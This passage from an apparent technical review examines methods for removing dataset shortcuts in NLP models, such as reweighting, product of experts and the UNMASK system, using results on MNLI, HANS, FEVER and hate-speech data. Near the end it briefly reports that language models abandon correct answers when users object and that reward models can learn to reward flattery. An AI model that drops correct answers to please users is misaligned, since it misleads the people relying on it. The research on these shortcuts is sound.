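|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.8% | 57.9% | 64.4% |
| Phrase-based weights | 85.5% | 61.7% | 66.5% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% | 65.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% |

Plain weights did at least as well as confidence regularization on both editions of FEVER Symmetric and lost only 0.3 points on the development set. The loss of accuracy is therefore not inherent in reweighting. The two right-hand columns also support the earlier explanation that the published scores for these weights, 61.6% and 66.5%, conflict because they come from different editions.

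An ablation tested parts of the method separately. One version trained the main model on the teacher's predictions without any change based on $b$. Another trained it on the original labels and weighted each example by the softened probability of its correct label.

| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3% | 61.1% |
| Teacher's predictions, unchanged | 84.6% | 64.4% |
| Example weights from softened predictions | 84.7% | 65.3% |
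| Confidence regularization | 84.3% | 69.1% |

Training the model to copy the teacher gained 3.3 points on HANS without using any information about overlap, so the method's 8-point gain is not all due to $b$. Weighting the examples gained 4.2 points on HANS without lowering accuracy on MNLI. These weights are much milder than $1-b$ because the softened probability stays above one third whenever the teacher's first choice is correct.

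Confidence regularization worked less well on Quora's question pairs. It raised accuracy on *PAWS* non-duplicates only from 9.8% to 19.8%, while the product reached 49.9%. On *PAWS* duplicates, it kept 91.0% accuracy, while the product fell to 71.0%. Its accuracy on Quora's own duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. Utama and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the training data. Overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the pairs, and $b$ exceeds 0.8 for 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most targets are therefore close to uniform, and the model learns little from them. Like weighting, the method needs counterexamples in the training data. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 *PAWS* pairs, confidence regularization reached 77.1% accuracy on the remaining pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training.

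### Dummy labels and hidden words

Soft label encoding, introduced by He, Deng and colleagues (2023) in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, adds a dummy label that takes part of the correct label's probability when an ordinary teacher model is very confident. On MNLI, when the teacher's confidence $c$ is above 0.9, the dummy label gets $s=\log_{1.48}(c+0.2)$ and the correct label keeps $1-s$. At a confidence of 0.99, the dummy label gets 0.44 and the correct label keeps 0.56. The model trains on the original labels for the first two passes, and its predictions on new data ignore the dummy label.

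This turns out to be a form of reweighting. Write $p_d$ for the probability of the dummy label and $q_y$ for that of the correct label among the real ones, so that $p_y=(1-p_d)\,q_y$. The loss on one example is then

$$-(1-s)\log q_y\;-\;\bigl[(1-s)\log(1-p_d)+s\log p_d\bigr].$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with an example weight of $1-s$. The second trains the model to predict $s$. The weights of confident examples range only from about 0.53 to 0.76, and on FEVER the teacher was that confident about more than 90% of in-distribution test examples. Weights this uniform seem unlikely to explain the results by themselves. Like focal loss, the method also can't distinguish examples the teacher classifies by solving the task from those it classifies using a shortcut.

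Li and colleagues leave labels and weights alone. Their method of hiding influential words, divergence-based regularization, masks three words in each example and adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{masked}},\,p_{\text{original}})$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

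Penalizing a model for changing its answer when a word is hidden teaches it to ignore that word. This produces the invariance Eisenstein describes when the word is irrelevant, but it is a mistake when the model needs the word, as it needs "not" in "The differential will not grow". Among the words the method selected in MNLI, "not", "no" and "never" were the most closely tied to contradiction. To limit the damage, Li and colleagues vary how often they mask words according to how one-sided their bias-only model's prediction from the selected words is. Compared with constant masking, this raised accuracy from 67.4% to 68.6% on HANS and from 83.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. But their bias-only model was right on 97% of a sample from MNLI's training data, well above BERT's accuracy on new examples, so it was probably using much more than shortcuts.

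The table compares the three alternatives with ordinary training in the same papers.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER development set | Symmetric, first edition | Symmetric, second edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularization | 84.3% → 84.3% | 61.1% → 69.1% | 85.8% → 86.4% | 57.9% → 60.5% | 64.4% → 66.2% |
| Soft label encoding | 84.5% → 81.2% | 62.4% → 68.1% | 85.6% → 87.5% | 55.1% → 60.3% | 62.2% → 66.9% |
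| Divergence-based regularization | 84.5% → 84.5% | 62.4% → 68.6% | 85.6% → 86.4% | 55.1% → 59.2% | 63.1% → 66.4% |

The differences on HANS are too small to rank the methods, since even five-run averages there have standard deviations of one to three points. Soft label encoding lost 3.3 points on MNLI, about as much as weighting by $1-b$ with a small-sample model. All three methods improved on ordinary training on FEVER's development set, but that does not show that they are harmless. Xiong and colleagues point out that the labels there are distributed differently from those in the training data, so a method can gain accuracy just by weakening the model's tendency to predict the most common training label.

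## Whether gains on challenge sets show that the shortcut is gone

In the comparisons so far, a higher score on HANS or FEVER Symmetric counts as a sign that a model relies less on the shortcut. A model can also gain on these sets by predicting non-entailment more often, or by switching to another shortcut they don't test. HANS covers only word overlap, so a good score there is little evidence about a model's reliance on negation.

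### Adding "not" without changing the label

He et al. measured the effect of negation with a stress test that Naik et al. built from MNLI in 2018. The test adds "false is not true" to each pair. Because this phrase is always true, the correct label stays the same, but every pair now contains "not". A second test adds "true is true", which lowers the word overlap between the two sentences. The table gives BERT's F1 scores for the entailed pairs.

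| Training | "false is not true" | "true is true" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| Residual fitting, hypothesis only | 7.3 | 27.5 |
| Residual fitting, handcrafted features | 4.3 | 15.0 |
| Residual fitting, bag of words | 17.9 | 18.3 |

The handcrafted features raised F1 on the first test only from 2.4 to 4.3. They had worked well on HANS, and because they include a flag for negation, one would expect them to help most on this test. Even the bag-of-words score of 17.9 means that BERT recognized only about 10% of the entailed pairs, assuming most of its entailment predictions were correct.

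He et al. explain that the added phrases break the link between "not" and contradiction but also produce sentences unlike those in the training data, a problem that residual fitting doesn't address. As evidence, they point out that the handcrafted model alone, which uses the negation flag directly, did not do much worse on the stress tests than on MNLI. That is a generous reading, since the model's F1 on the negation test averages 47 over the three labels, compared with 65% accuracy on MNLI.

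BERT's other scores support the explanation better. Its F1 for contradictions was still 81.1 with ordinary training. If it had called every entailed pair a contradiction, that score could not have exceeded about 67, given roughly equal numbers of each label. It must have labeled most of the entailed pairs neutral, whereas the negation shortcut would have led it to label them contradictions.

The second test can serve as a rough control. "True is true" contains no negation, yet adding it left ordinary BERT with an F1 of only 19.2, so much of the damage probably comes from adding any odd phrase. The gap between the two columns then measures sensitivity to negation better than the first column alone. The gap is 16.8 points for ordinary training, 10.7 with the handcrafted features and 0.4 with the bag-of-words model, so the bag-of-words correction may have removed most of the effect of "not",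 even though the model still fails the test. The two phrases also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Small gains on other datasets

If a correction removes a model's reliance on shortcuts specific to one dataset, the model should do better on data that other people collected differently. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other datasets. The table gives its accuracy.

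| Test data | Ordinary | Debiased focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 57.05% | 57.91% | 57.28% |
| AddOneRTE (effect of adding an adjective) | 87.34% | 88.89% | 87.86% |
| DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | 49.50% | 50.68% | 50.14% |
| SPR (properties of a verb's participants) | 59.85% | 61.41% | 62.45% |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | 53.16% | 54.77% | 53.51% |
| JOCI | 50.06% | 51.13% | 50.85% |
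| MPE (several premises) | 69.50% | 70.20% | 70.10% |
| SciTail (science questions) | 67.64% | 69.33% | 71.40% |
| GLUE diagnostic test | 54.08% | 54.80% | 54.71% |
| Quora question pairs | 67.78% | 69.28% | 68.61% |
| MNLI, first set | 74.40% | 73.58% | 73.61% |
| MNLI, second set | 73.98% | 74.00% | 73.49% |

Both methods improved accuracy on all ten datasets outside MNLI, by an average of 1.2 points for the focal loss and 1.1 for the product of experts. Neither helped on MNLI, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues expected because MNLI contains much the same shortcuts as SNLI. This pattern is consistent with the corrections having reduced the models' reliance on SNLI's shortcuts.

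The gains are much smaller than those on the challenge sets, and part of them may come from tuning. The strength of the correction was chosen separately for each dataset from seven values, using validation data that in most cases came from the same dataset. Ordinary training had no such setting. The product's average gain also depends heavily on SciTail and SPR, because the product gained less than a point on each of the other eight datasets. On DPR, all three models did about as well as guessing.

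### The other end of word overlap

HANS tests reliance on word overlap only with pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Rajaee and colleagues found that earlier work had overlooked the opposite case, in which models take low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them on SNLI pairs grouped by overlap.

| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
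|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 60% to 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 20% to 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Under 20%, but not zero | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

One entailed pair with no word overlap has the premise "A couple sits in the grass" and the hypothesis "People are outside." Such pairs often require knowledge of synonyms or of the world, so models may get some of them wrong because they are hard. Difficulty alone would not explain why accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rises as overlap falls.

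Rajaee and colleagues then tested three remedies. The first trains the model for 20 passes instead of three. The second gives it another round of training on about 66,000 examples that a bag-of-words model never learned, or learned and then forgot. The third is a product of experts with TinyBERT.

| Training (BERT) | HANS | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 98.5% | 29.3% |
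| 20 passes | 65.8% | 99.0% | 32.6% |
| Second round on forgotten examples | 73.8% | 91.8% | 55.9% |
| Product with TinyBERT | 66.9% | 71.6% | 62.2% |

Product of experts gained 32.9 points on the non-entailed pairs and lost 26.9 on the entailed ones. Much of its improvement therefore came from predicting entailment less often. At low overlap, which HANS doesn't test, models already predict entailment too rarely. None of the remedies helped there, and Rajaee and colleagues found that some made results worse.

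They also tested whether the second round of training works because it contains many counterexamples to the overlap rule. Removing all the non-entailed pairs with full overlap from that round barely changed the results. The model had already seen those pairs in the first round, so they may still have contributed. But the result casts doubt on the usual explanation that HANS scores rise because the model trains more on examples like those in HANS.

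### Higher scores from the same model

Overall scores can also hide how narrow a gain is. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022) retrained BERT five times with each of several corrections and reported accuracy for each kind of HANS template. Their example weight is $1/b$.

| Training | HANS | Not entailed, rearranged words | Not entailed, unbroken sequence | Not entailed, complete clause |
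|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.6% | 71.0% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Weight $1/b$ | 67.0% | 69.8% | 11.0% | 23.7% |
| Confidence regularization | 66.3% | 72.8% | 8.2% | 22.6% |
| Product of experts | 69.9% | 75.7% | 13.8% | 37.0% |

Nearly all of the gain from weighting came from the complete clauses. When the hypothesis copied an unbroken sequence from the premise, the weighted model still got 89% of the non-entailed pairs wrong. On fact verification, weighting raised accuracy on the first edition of FEVER Symmetric from 57.4% to 60.7% but lowered it on the second from 63.9% to 62.9%, so testing on only one edition could suggest either that weighting helps or that it hurts.

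Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also raised scores without any retraining. When the model makes a prediction, they subtract a multiple of the bias-only model's output from the main model's output:

$$\text{score}_k = p_k - c\,b_k,$$

where $p_k$ and $b_k$ are the two models' outputs for label $k$ and $c$ sets the strength of the correction. This raised ordinary BERT's accuracy on HANS from 65.6% to 68.1%, more than weighting had. The two models together rely less on overlap, but BERT itself is exactly the same as before. A higher HANS score therefore doesn't require the main model to have learned anything new about language.

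### Switching to a hidden shortcut

Real datasets contain an unknown number of shortcuts, so after a correction discourages one, it is hard to tell what the model uses. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) avoids this problem by building six tasks with two shortcuts each. The correction targets one shortcut, and the other represents an unnoticed shortcut.

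Three tasks use pairs of number sequences. For example, the model has to decide whether one sequence starts with a larger number than the other. The known shortcut is an added "1" or "2" that indicates the label, and the hidden one is a number that appears at the same position near the end of both sequences. The other three tasks use English sentences. In one, the model has to tell synonyms from antonyms in sentences such as "What the group hate most is the sickness." The known shortcut in that task is "like" or "love" in place of "hate", and the hidden one is an added opening phrase that either matches in both sentences or differs.

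Ravichander and colleagues measured reliance on a shortcut as the probability that the model predicts the label the shortcut indicates. In the test data, each shortcut is independent of the correct answer, so a model that ignores it should score about 0.5. The table shows five-run averages for ordinary BERT and for BERT trained on examples weighted by $1-b$. The last column gives accuracy on test data without either shortcut.

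| Task | Known shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 0.99 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.59 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.61 → 0.90 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Check whether a sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | 0.98 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 1.00 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 1.00 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| Statements with "and" and "or" | 0.85 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.90 | 100.0% → 99.7% |
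| What a pronoun refers to | 0.92 → 0.47 | 0.73 → 1.00 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

Weighting worked almost perfectly against the known shortcut, which is evidence that weights can sometimes remove a shortcut. However, the bias probabilities came from a model that used exactly the planted feature, which is rarely possible with real data. After weighting, the model also relied more on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks and did not improve on most of them. A challenge set for the known shortcut would have made all six corrections look successful.

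The product of experts had similar effects, although it increased reliance on the hidden shortcut less in the sum-comparison task (0.63) and the logic task (0.75). Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increases this reliance, but their own figures show that it fell in three of the six tasks with confidence regularization. In one of these, the pronoun task, it fell from 0.73 to 0.65, but the model still used the known shortcut (0.68) and still answered at chance level.

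When the experiment was repeated with no hidden shortcut, weighting raised accuracy on comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%, but lowered it slightly on comparing sums and left it near 50% on the divisibility and pronoun tasks. Removing a shortcut seems to help when the model can learn the real task and has no easier alternative. The overall pattern was the same for DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model than BERT.

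The same switch could happen between negation and word overlap, but the evidence from real data is weak. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues corrected only for clues in the hypothesis, the model's score on HANS fell slightly, which could mean that it had switched to word overlap. But the fall was smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9 points across runs of ordinary training.

### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

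Researchers can examine a model's representations, the numbers it computes for each sentence pair, instead of testing its predictions. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on these representations to detect whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Half of the pairs had this property, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

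A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much training it needed, so they also measured compression:

$$C=\frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}}$$

Compression is the number of bits needed to send the answers for $n$ pairs with $K$ equally likely answers, divided by the number needed with help from a probe that learns from the answers already sent. With 18,542 pairs and two possible answers, sending the answers without the probe takes 18,542 bits. A compression of 3.2 reduces this to about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.8 reduces it to about 3,900. Higher compression means that the property is easier to extract.

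| Model | Probe accuracy | Compression | HANS, not entailed, rearranged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random parameters | 59.7% | 1.4 | – |
| BERT before training on MNLI | 77.4% | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training on MNLI | 88.8% | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product, overlap features | 91.7% | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 92.6% | 4.0 | 67.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 93.6% | 4.8 | 75.3% |

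The corrected models did better on HANS, but overlap was easier to extract from them. In a similar test for hypotheses that copy a sequence from the premise, models that improved more on HANS tended to have larger gains in compression, with a correlation of 0.63.

These results show that the corrections don't erase overlap information from the model, but they don't show that the model uses it as a shortcut. BERT had a probe accuracy of 77.4% before it was trained on any NLI labels, when it could not yet have associated overlap with entailment. A model may also need to detect overlap to avoid being misled by it, for example by giving more weight to word order when all the words match. Joshi and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since removing overlap from a model's representation made the model worse at non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Ravichander and colleagues tested predictions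 instead of representations because a model may not use the information that a probe can find.

### Tuning on the test set and differences between runs

Challenge-set scores can also be misleading when researchers tune their settings on the test set. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty in learned-mixin this way, as some earlier researchers had done, and called it an important caveat. A validation set with a related but different shift would have avoided the problem, but none of their datasets had one. Their values ranged from 0.005 for two of the planted shortcuts to 2.0 for *Adversarial SQuAD*, so no default would have suited every dataset.

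Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues show how much tuning on the challenge set can matter. To make a fair comparison with Clark and colleagues, they also tried five values of $\gamma$ on HANS and reported the best, $\gamma=3$. This raised HANS accuracy from 69.3% with their usual setting to 72.0%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.0% to 82.8%.

Random variation makes this problem worse. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, which sets the example order and the initial values of any new parameters, can get very different HANS scores. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, ordinary BERT averaged 38.9% over five seeds on non-entailed pairs with rearranged words, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five such runs would score about 61% on average, not far below the 65.3% average for the product of experts.

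Differences between papers are even larger. On the same kind of pairs, ordinary BERT scored 9.5% in *UNMASK*, 38.9% in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments and 71.0% in those by Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues. A corrected model's score therefore means little without a score for an ordinary model from the same code, and both models need several runs.

### Evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut

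The most direct evidence would come from changing the shortcut while keeping the correct answer the same. A model that ignores the shortcut should make the same predictions before and after the change. Clark and colleagues did something close to this with their planted tokens. For the Indicator version, they tested each model twice on the same MNLI pairs, once with tokens as informative as those in training and once with random tokens.

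| Training | Informative tokens | Random tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.49% | 69.36% | 17.1 |
| Weight $1-b$ | 82.74% | 75.44% | 7.3 |
| Product of experts | 81.32% | 76.27% | 5.1 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 77.65% | 76.77% | 0.9 |
| Random tokens in training | 78.94% | 78.94% | 0.0 |

The product is almost as accurate as learned-mixin on random tokens, but the differences show that it still relied on the token. Learned-mixin had nearly stopped relying on it, although its penalty was tuned on the test data. Weighting left more than 40% of the original difference.

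This comparison has an advantage over the permutation test that Serrano and colleagues used, because it doesn't involve two groups of examples that may differ in difficulty. But it is harder to make with natural shortcuts. Adding or removing "not" usually changes the correct label, and adding a phrase that contains "not" but leaves the label unchanged makes the sentence strange, as in the stress test. The comparison would also need a control phrase that is equally strange but has no negation.

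FEVER Symmetric allows another test for the shortcut, because each claim in it occurs once with each label. Suppose "did not" occurs in 100 test pairs, 50 supported and 50 refuted. A model that gets all 50 refuted pairs and 16 of the supported ones right has an accuracy of 66%, and so does one that gets 33 of each right. But the first predicts "refuted" 84 times and the second 50 times, so only the first is biased toward the label that the phrase suggests. Researchers could report the number of "refuted" predictions next to accuracy without collecting new data.

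Even a count of exactly 50 would be evidence only about that phrase. In Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, the weighted models passed the equivalent test for the known shortcut while relying almost entirely on the hidden one in three of the six tasks. To detect such a switch, researchers also need test data from sources that don't share the training set's patterns, and accuracy on that data has to rise by more than it varies between runs.

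## What a project must know before it can reweight

Researchers who reweighted NLI data from 2019 on could use other people's work, which had identified the main shortcuts and produced test sets on which those shortcuts fail. Most projects start without either. A company that trains a classifier on its own customers' messages needs five things before it can compute useful weights and check that they worked.

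| What the project needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| A named shortcut | The weights leave it in place, and correcting a different shortcut can make the model rely on it more |
| A way to detect it in every example | Undetected examples keep their old weights, so part of the correlation remains |
| Counterexamples in the data | No weights can balance the labels, as with "nobody is" in SNLI |
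| A target label distribution | The weights may leave too much of the correlation or remove real signal |
| Validation data in which the shortcut fails | The project may choose settings that preserve the shortcut |

Methods that work without identifying the shortcut don't need the first two, but someone still has to choose their settings. ShortcutScore, for example, needs 500 clean validation examples.

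Detection can fail even for a shortcut as simple as negation. *UNMASK*, an automated system for finding shortcuts, flags negation in MNLI hypotheses with a list of 21 words that includes "not", "never" and "can't" but omits "nobody", "neither" and "cannot". Suppose a detector finds only 80 of the 100 negated sentences in the earlier example, and 90% of those 80 are contradictions. Importance weights reduce the share of contradictions to a third among the 80, but it stays at 90% among the other 20. Contradictions then carry 45% of the weight across all 100 sentences instead of 33%.

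Language models can detect features that no word list captures, such as a flattering tone, but they make mistakes. *UNMASK* tested three models on ten simple features that a program can check exactly. Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 93.9% of the time, and the weakest model 79.3%. On conditions that combine or negate several checks, the weakest model's agreement fell to 58.2%.

The target distribution has to come from the setting where the model will be used. Equal label shares require no data, but they are a guess. To learn what share of a site's comments mentioning "gay" are toxic, a moderator has to label a random sample of those comments. About 400 labeled comments would be enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points.

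### Racial bias in a hate-speech classifier

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, applied Schuster and colleagues' phrase weights to Twitter. They used one dataset of 19,697 tweets labeled racist, sexist or neither, and another of 24,783 tweets labeled hateful, offensive or neither. They used an optimizer to find weights that balanced the two-word phrases in the training tweets, then trained BERT on the weighted examples. Phrases containing "islam" and "muslims" were strongly associated with the racist label, and phrases containing "women" and "feminism" with the sexist one.

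Mozafari and colleagues could compute the weights from the tweets and their labels alone, but they needed outside information to measure racial bias because neither dataset records who wrote a tweet. They used a collection in which other researchers had matched tweets to US census areas and estimated how closely each tweet's language fits that of different groups. They drew 10,000 tweets that fit African American English and 10,000 that fit white Americans' English, then averaged the probability the classifier gave each label.

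| Label | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 4.9% → 2.8% | 0.5% → 0.7% | 10.6 → 3.7 |
| Sexist | 16.2% → 23.6% | 5.5% → 9.2% | 2.9 → 2.6 |
| Hateful | 5.8% → 4.3% | 2.6% → 3.1% | 2.2 → 1.4 |
| Offensive | 36.0% → 19.3% | 14.3% → 10.6% | 2.5 → 1.8 |

All four ratios fell. The paper says the ratio for racism fell "by 6.8 times", but 6.8 is roughly the difference between the ratios before and after reweighting, and the actual reduction is about two thirds. The smaller ratio for sexism is no improvement for the people affected, because both groups' rates rose and the gap between them grew from 10.7 to 14.4 points. These figures use a weighted rate for African American English derived from the published ratio.

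The weights also made the classifier less accurate on its own test data. F1 fell from 81 to 78 on the first dataset and from 91 to 86 on the second. Some loss is expected, as on FEVER's development set. The results in the table may be slightly optimistic, because Mozafari and colleagues tried four classifier designs and reported the one with the best bias results.

After weighting, the classifier still gave every negative label more often to text in African American English. One likely reason is that the weights balanced phrases and not dialect. One racial slur was thirty times as common in the African American sample as in the other, and a second offensive word was five times as common. Speakers of the dialect use both words in everyday conversation.

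A second reason is that the labels may be wrong. According to Mozafari and colleagues, annotators often marked tweets with such words as hateful or offensive without considering the speaker or the context. A friendly tweet that contains the slur should be a counterexample to the shortcut, but if an annotator has labeled it hateful, it supports the shortcut. The weights then reduce the tweet's influence without correcting its label.

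The experiment's target, a ratio of 1 between the two rates, is also unjustified because it assumes that both samples contain the same share of abuse. The analysis uses no abuse labels for the 20,000 tweets, so it can't show how many of the classifier's decisions were mistakes.

### Why several shortcuts are harder than one

Each example has only one weight, however many shortcuts it contains. To remove the combined effect of several shortcuts, the weights have to balance the labels within every combination of shortcuts, and some combinations are rare.

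Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels and several shortcuts, each of which points to the correct label in 90% of the examples. The shortcuts are independent of each other given the label. The table shows how much data would remain after weighting.

| Shortcuts | Examples in which all are wrong | Largest importance weight | Effective sample size | Effective sample size, cheapest weights |
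|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 1% | 41 | 5.8% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 365 | 0.7% | 10% |

The standard importance weights keep every combination of shortcuts as common as before. The weights that preserve the largest effective sample size balance the labels just as well, but they give more influence to examples in which the shortcuts disagree, because the labels there are already balanced or nearly so. For a dataset of MNLI's size, correcting three such shortcuts would leave the equivalent of about 2,900 examples with the standard weights and 40,000 with these.

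Shortcuts in real data are rarely independent. For example, three of the ten patterns that *UNMASK* selected in MNLI are different measures of word overlap, so a pair that has one often has the others too. If two features nearly always occur together, a researcher may not need to balance them separately, but can't easily tell which one the model uses.

### Shortcuts proposed by a language model

*UNMASK*, published in August 2026, automates finding shortcuts and writing the code that detects them. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes patterns that seem unnecessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python, such as a test for whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code for errors.

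On MNLI this produced 625 proposals. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. A statistical test then kept the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. The test measures the association as an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The ten highest-scoring patterns went on to the next stage.

That stage tests whether a trained model uses the pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the rewritten examples without seeing the intended label. The system counts a pattern as exploited if removing it lowers the model's probability for the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

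| Pattern in MNLI | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There" or a form of "be" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 points | BERT |
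| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The researchers conclude from the last row that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. The conclusion is reasonable, but this row is poor evidence for it. The 7.4-point fall is almost as large as the one for negation, and the test had only 27 edited pairs, too few to detect an effect of that size reliably.

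Film reviews give better evidence that the test can reject a pattern. The statistical stage selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to recognize. When GPT-4o removed these words but kept the sentiment, BERT's probabilities changed by less than one point on average, and the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns that had enough data to test.

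The test depends on the quality of the edits. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The other five MNLI edits were borderline cases, such as "never" softened to "rarely". If the correct label changed in 10% of the pairs, even a model that used no shortcuts could lower its average probability for the old label by up to ten points, as much as several of the falls in the table. Control edits that changed other words but kept the pattern would show how much of the fall comes from rewriting alone.

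Edits can also remove too little. In one published example, GPT-4o replaced "neither" and "no one knows" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code no longer detected negation, but a model that associates negative wording with contradiction could still use the new words. Most edits also remove several patterns together, so the fall for each pattern may include the effects of removing others.

*UNMASK* rediscovered overlap and negation on MNLI, but that doesn't show it would find unknown shortcuts in new data. Papers had described both by 2019, and GPT-4o was probably trained on some of them. On *CivilComments*, a dataset of toxic comments, *UNMASK* found words for six of the eight identity groups that annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". It also misses shortcuts in topic or style that can't be written as a line of code. A full run on MNLI costs only $9.54 in model fees, including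 $6.89 for writing the edits.

### Correcting the discovered shortcuts together

The researchers used the confirmed patterns to compare several corrections. One was a product of experts whose bias-only model sees only which patterns are present. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 63.8%. Adding example weights that balance each pattern raised accuracy to 65.0%, but this further gain is much smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy on MNLI fell by about a point. Even with the added weights, BERT still misclassified more than 80% of HANS's non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis copies an unbroken sequence from the premise.

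The ranking was different on *CivilComments*, where the measure is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

| Training (BERT) | HANS | *CivilComments*, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Product of experts | 63.8% | 66.0% |
| Product with example weights | 65.0% | 64.7% |
| Full retraining on balanced groups | 56.8% | 67.0% |

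Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups did better still on *CivilComments*, reaching 71.8%. This roughly matched an earlier result of 70.1% that required human labels for the identity groups. On NLI, the same method did not improve robustness and lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points.

The edited examples can also serve as validation data. On MNLI, retraining the final layer reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts. This measure alone favors retraining the final layer, which did not help on HANS. The reason may be that a less confident model's probabilities change less after any edit. A project that uses such edits for validation therefore also needs to check accuracy on them.

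More features do not always help, either. On *CivilComments*, a product based on simple word statistics reached 69.3% in the worst group, while the patterns from *UNMASK* reached 66.0%. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of finding features, the *UNMASK* patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identity groups but less accurate on toxic ones. A stronger correction can therefore reduce the number of harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic while causing the classifier to miss more abuse.

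### Larger language models and reward models

The causal tests in *UNMASK* cover only BERT and RoBERTa. Sun and Troitskii found overlap shortcuts in models with up to 7 billion parameters, which suggests that size alone doesn't prevent them. But they studied models fine-tuned for a task, and their finding may not apply to the largest models of 2026, which often work from instructions alone. The example-weighting experiments in large models described above did not address negation or overlap shortcuts.

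Large models do have other shortcuts. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which language models abandoned correct answers when users objected and switched answers when the order of the options changed.

Some of these habits may come from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If they usually preferred longer or more flattering answers, it can learn to reward length or flattery. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, try to correct several such shortcuts together. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. The usual loss is $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.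 Their method, PRISM, changes it to

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r_w-r_l-\lambda_1K\bigr)+\lambda_2\sum_j\rho_j^2,$$

averaged over the training pairs. $K$ measures how similar the two answers are in the named features and approaches 1 when they are alike. The correlation between the scores and feature $j$ within a batch is $\rho_j$.

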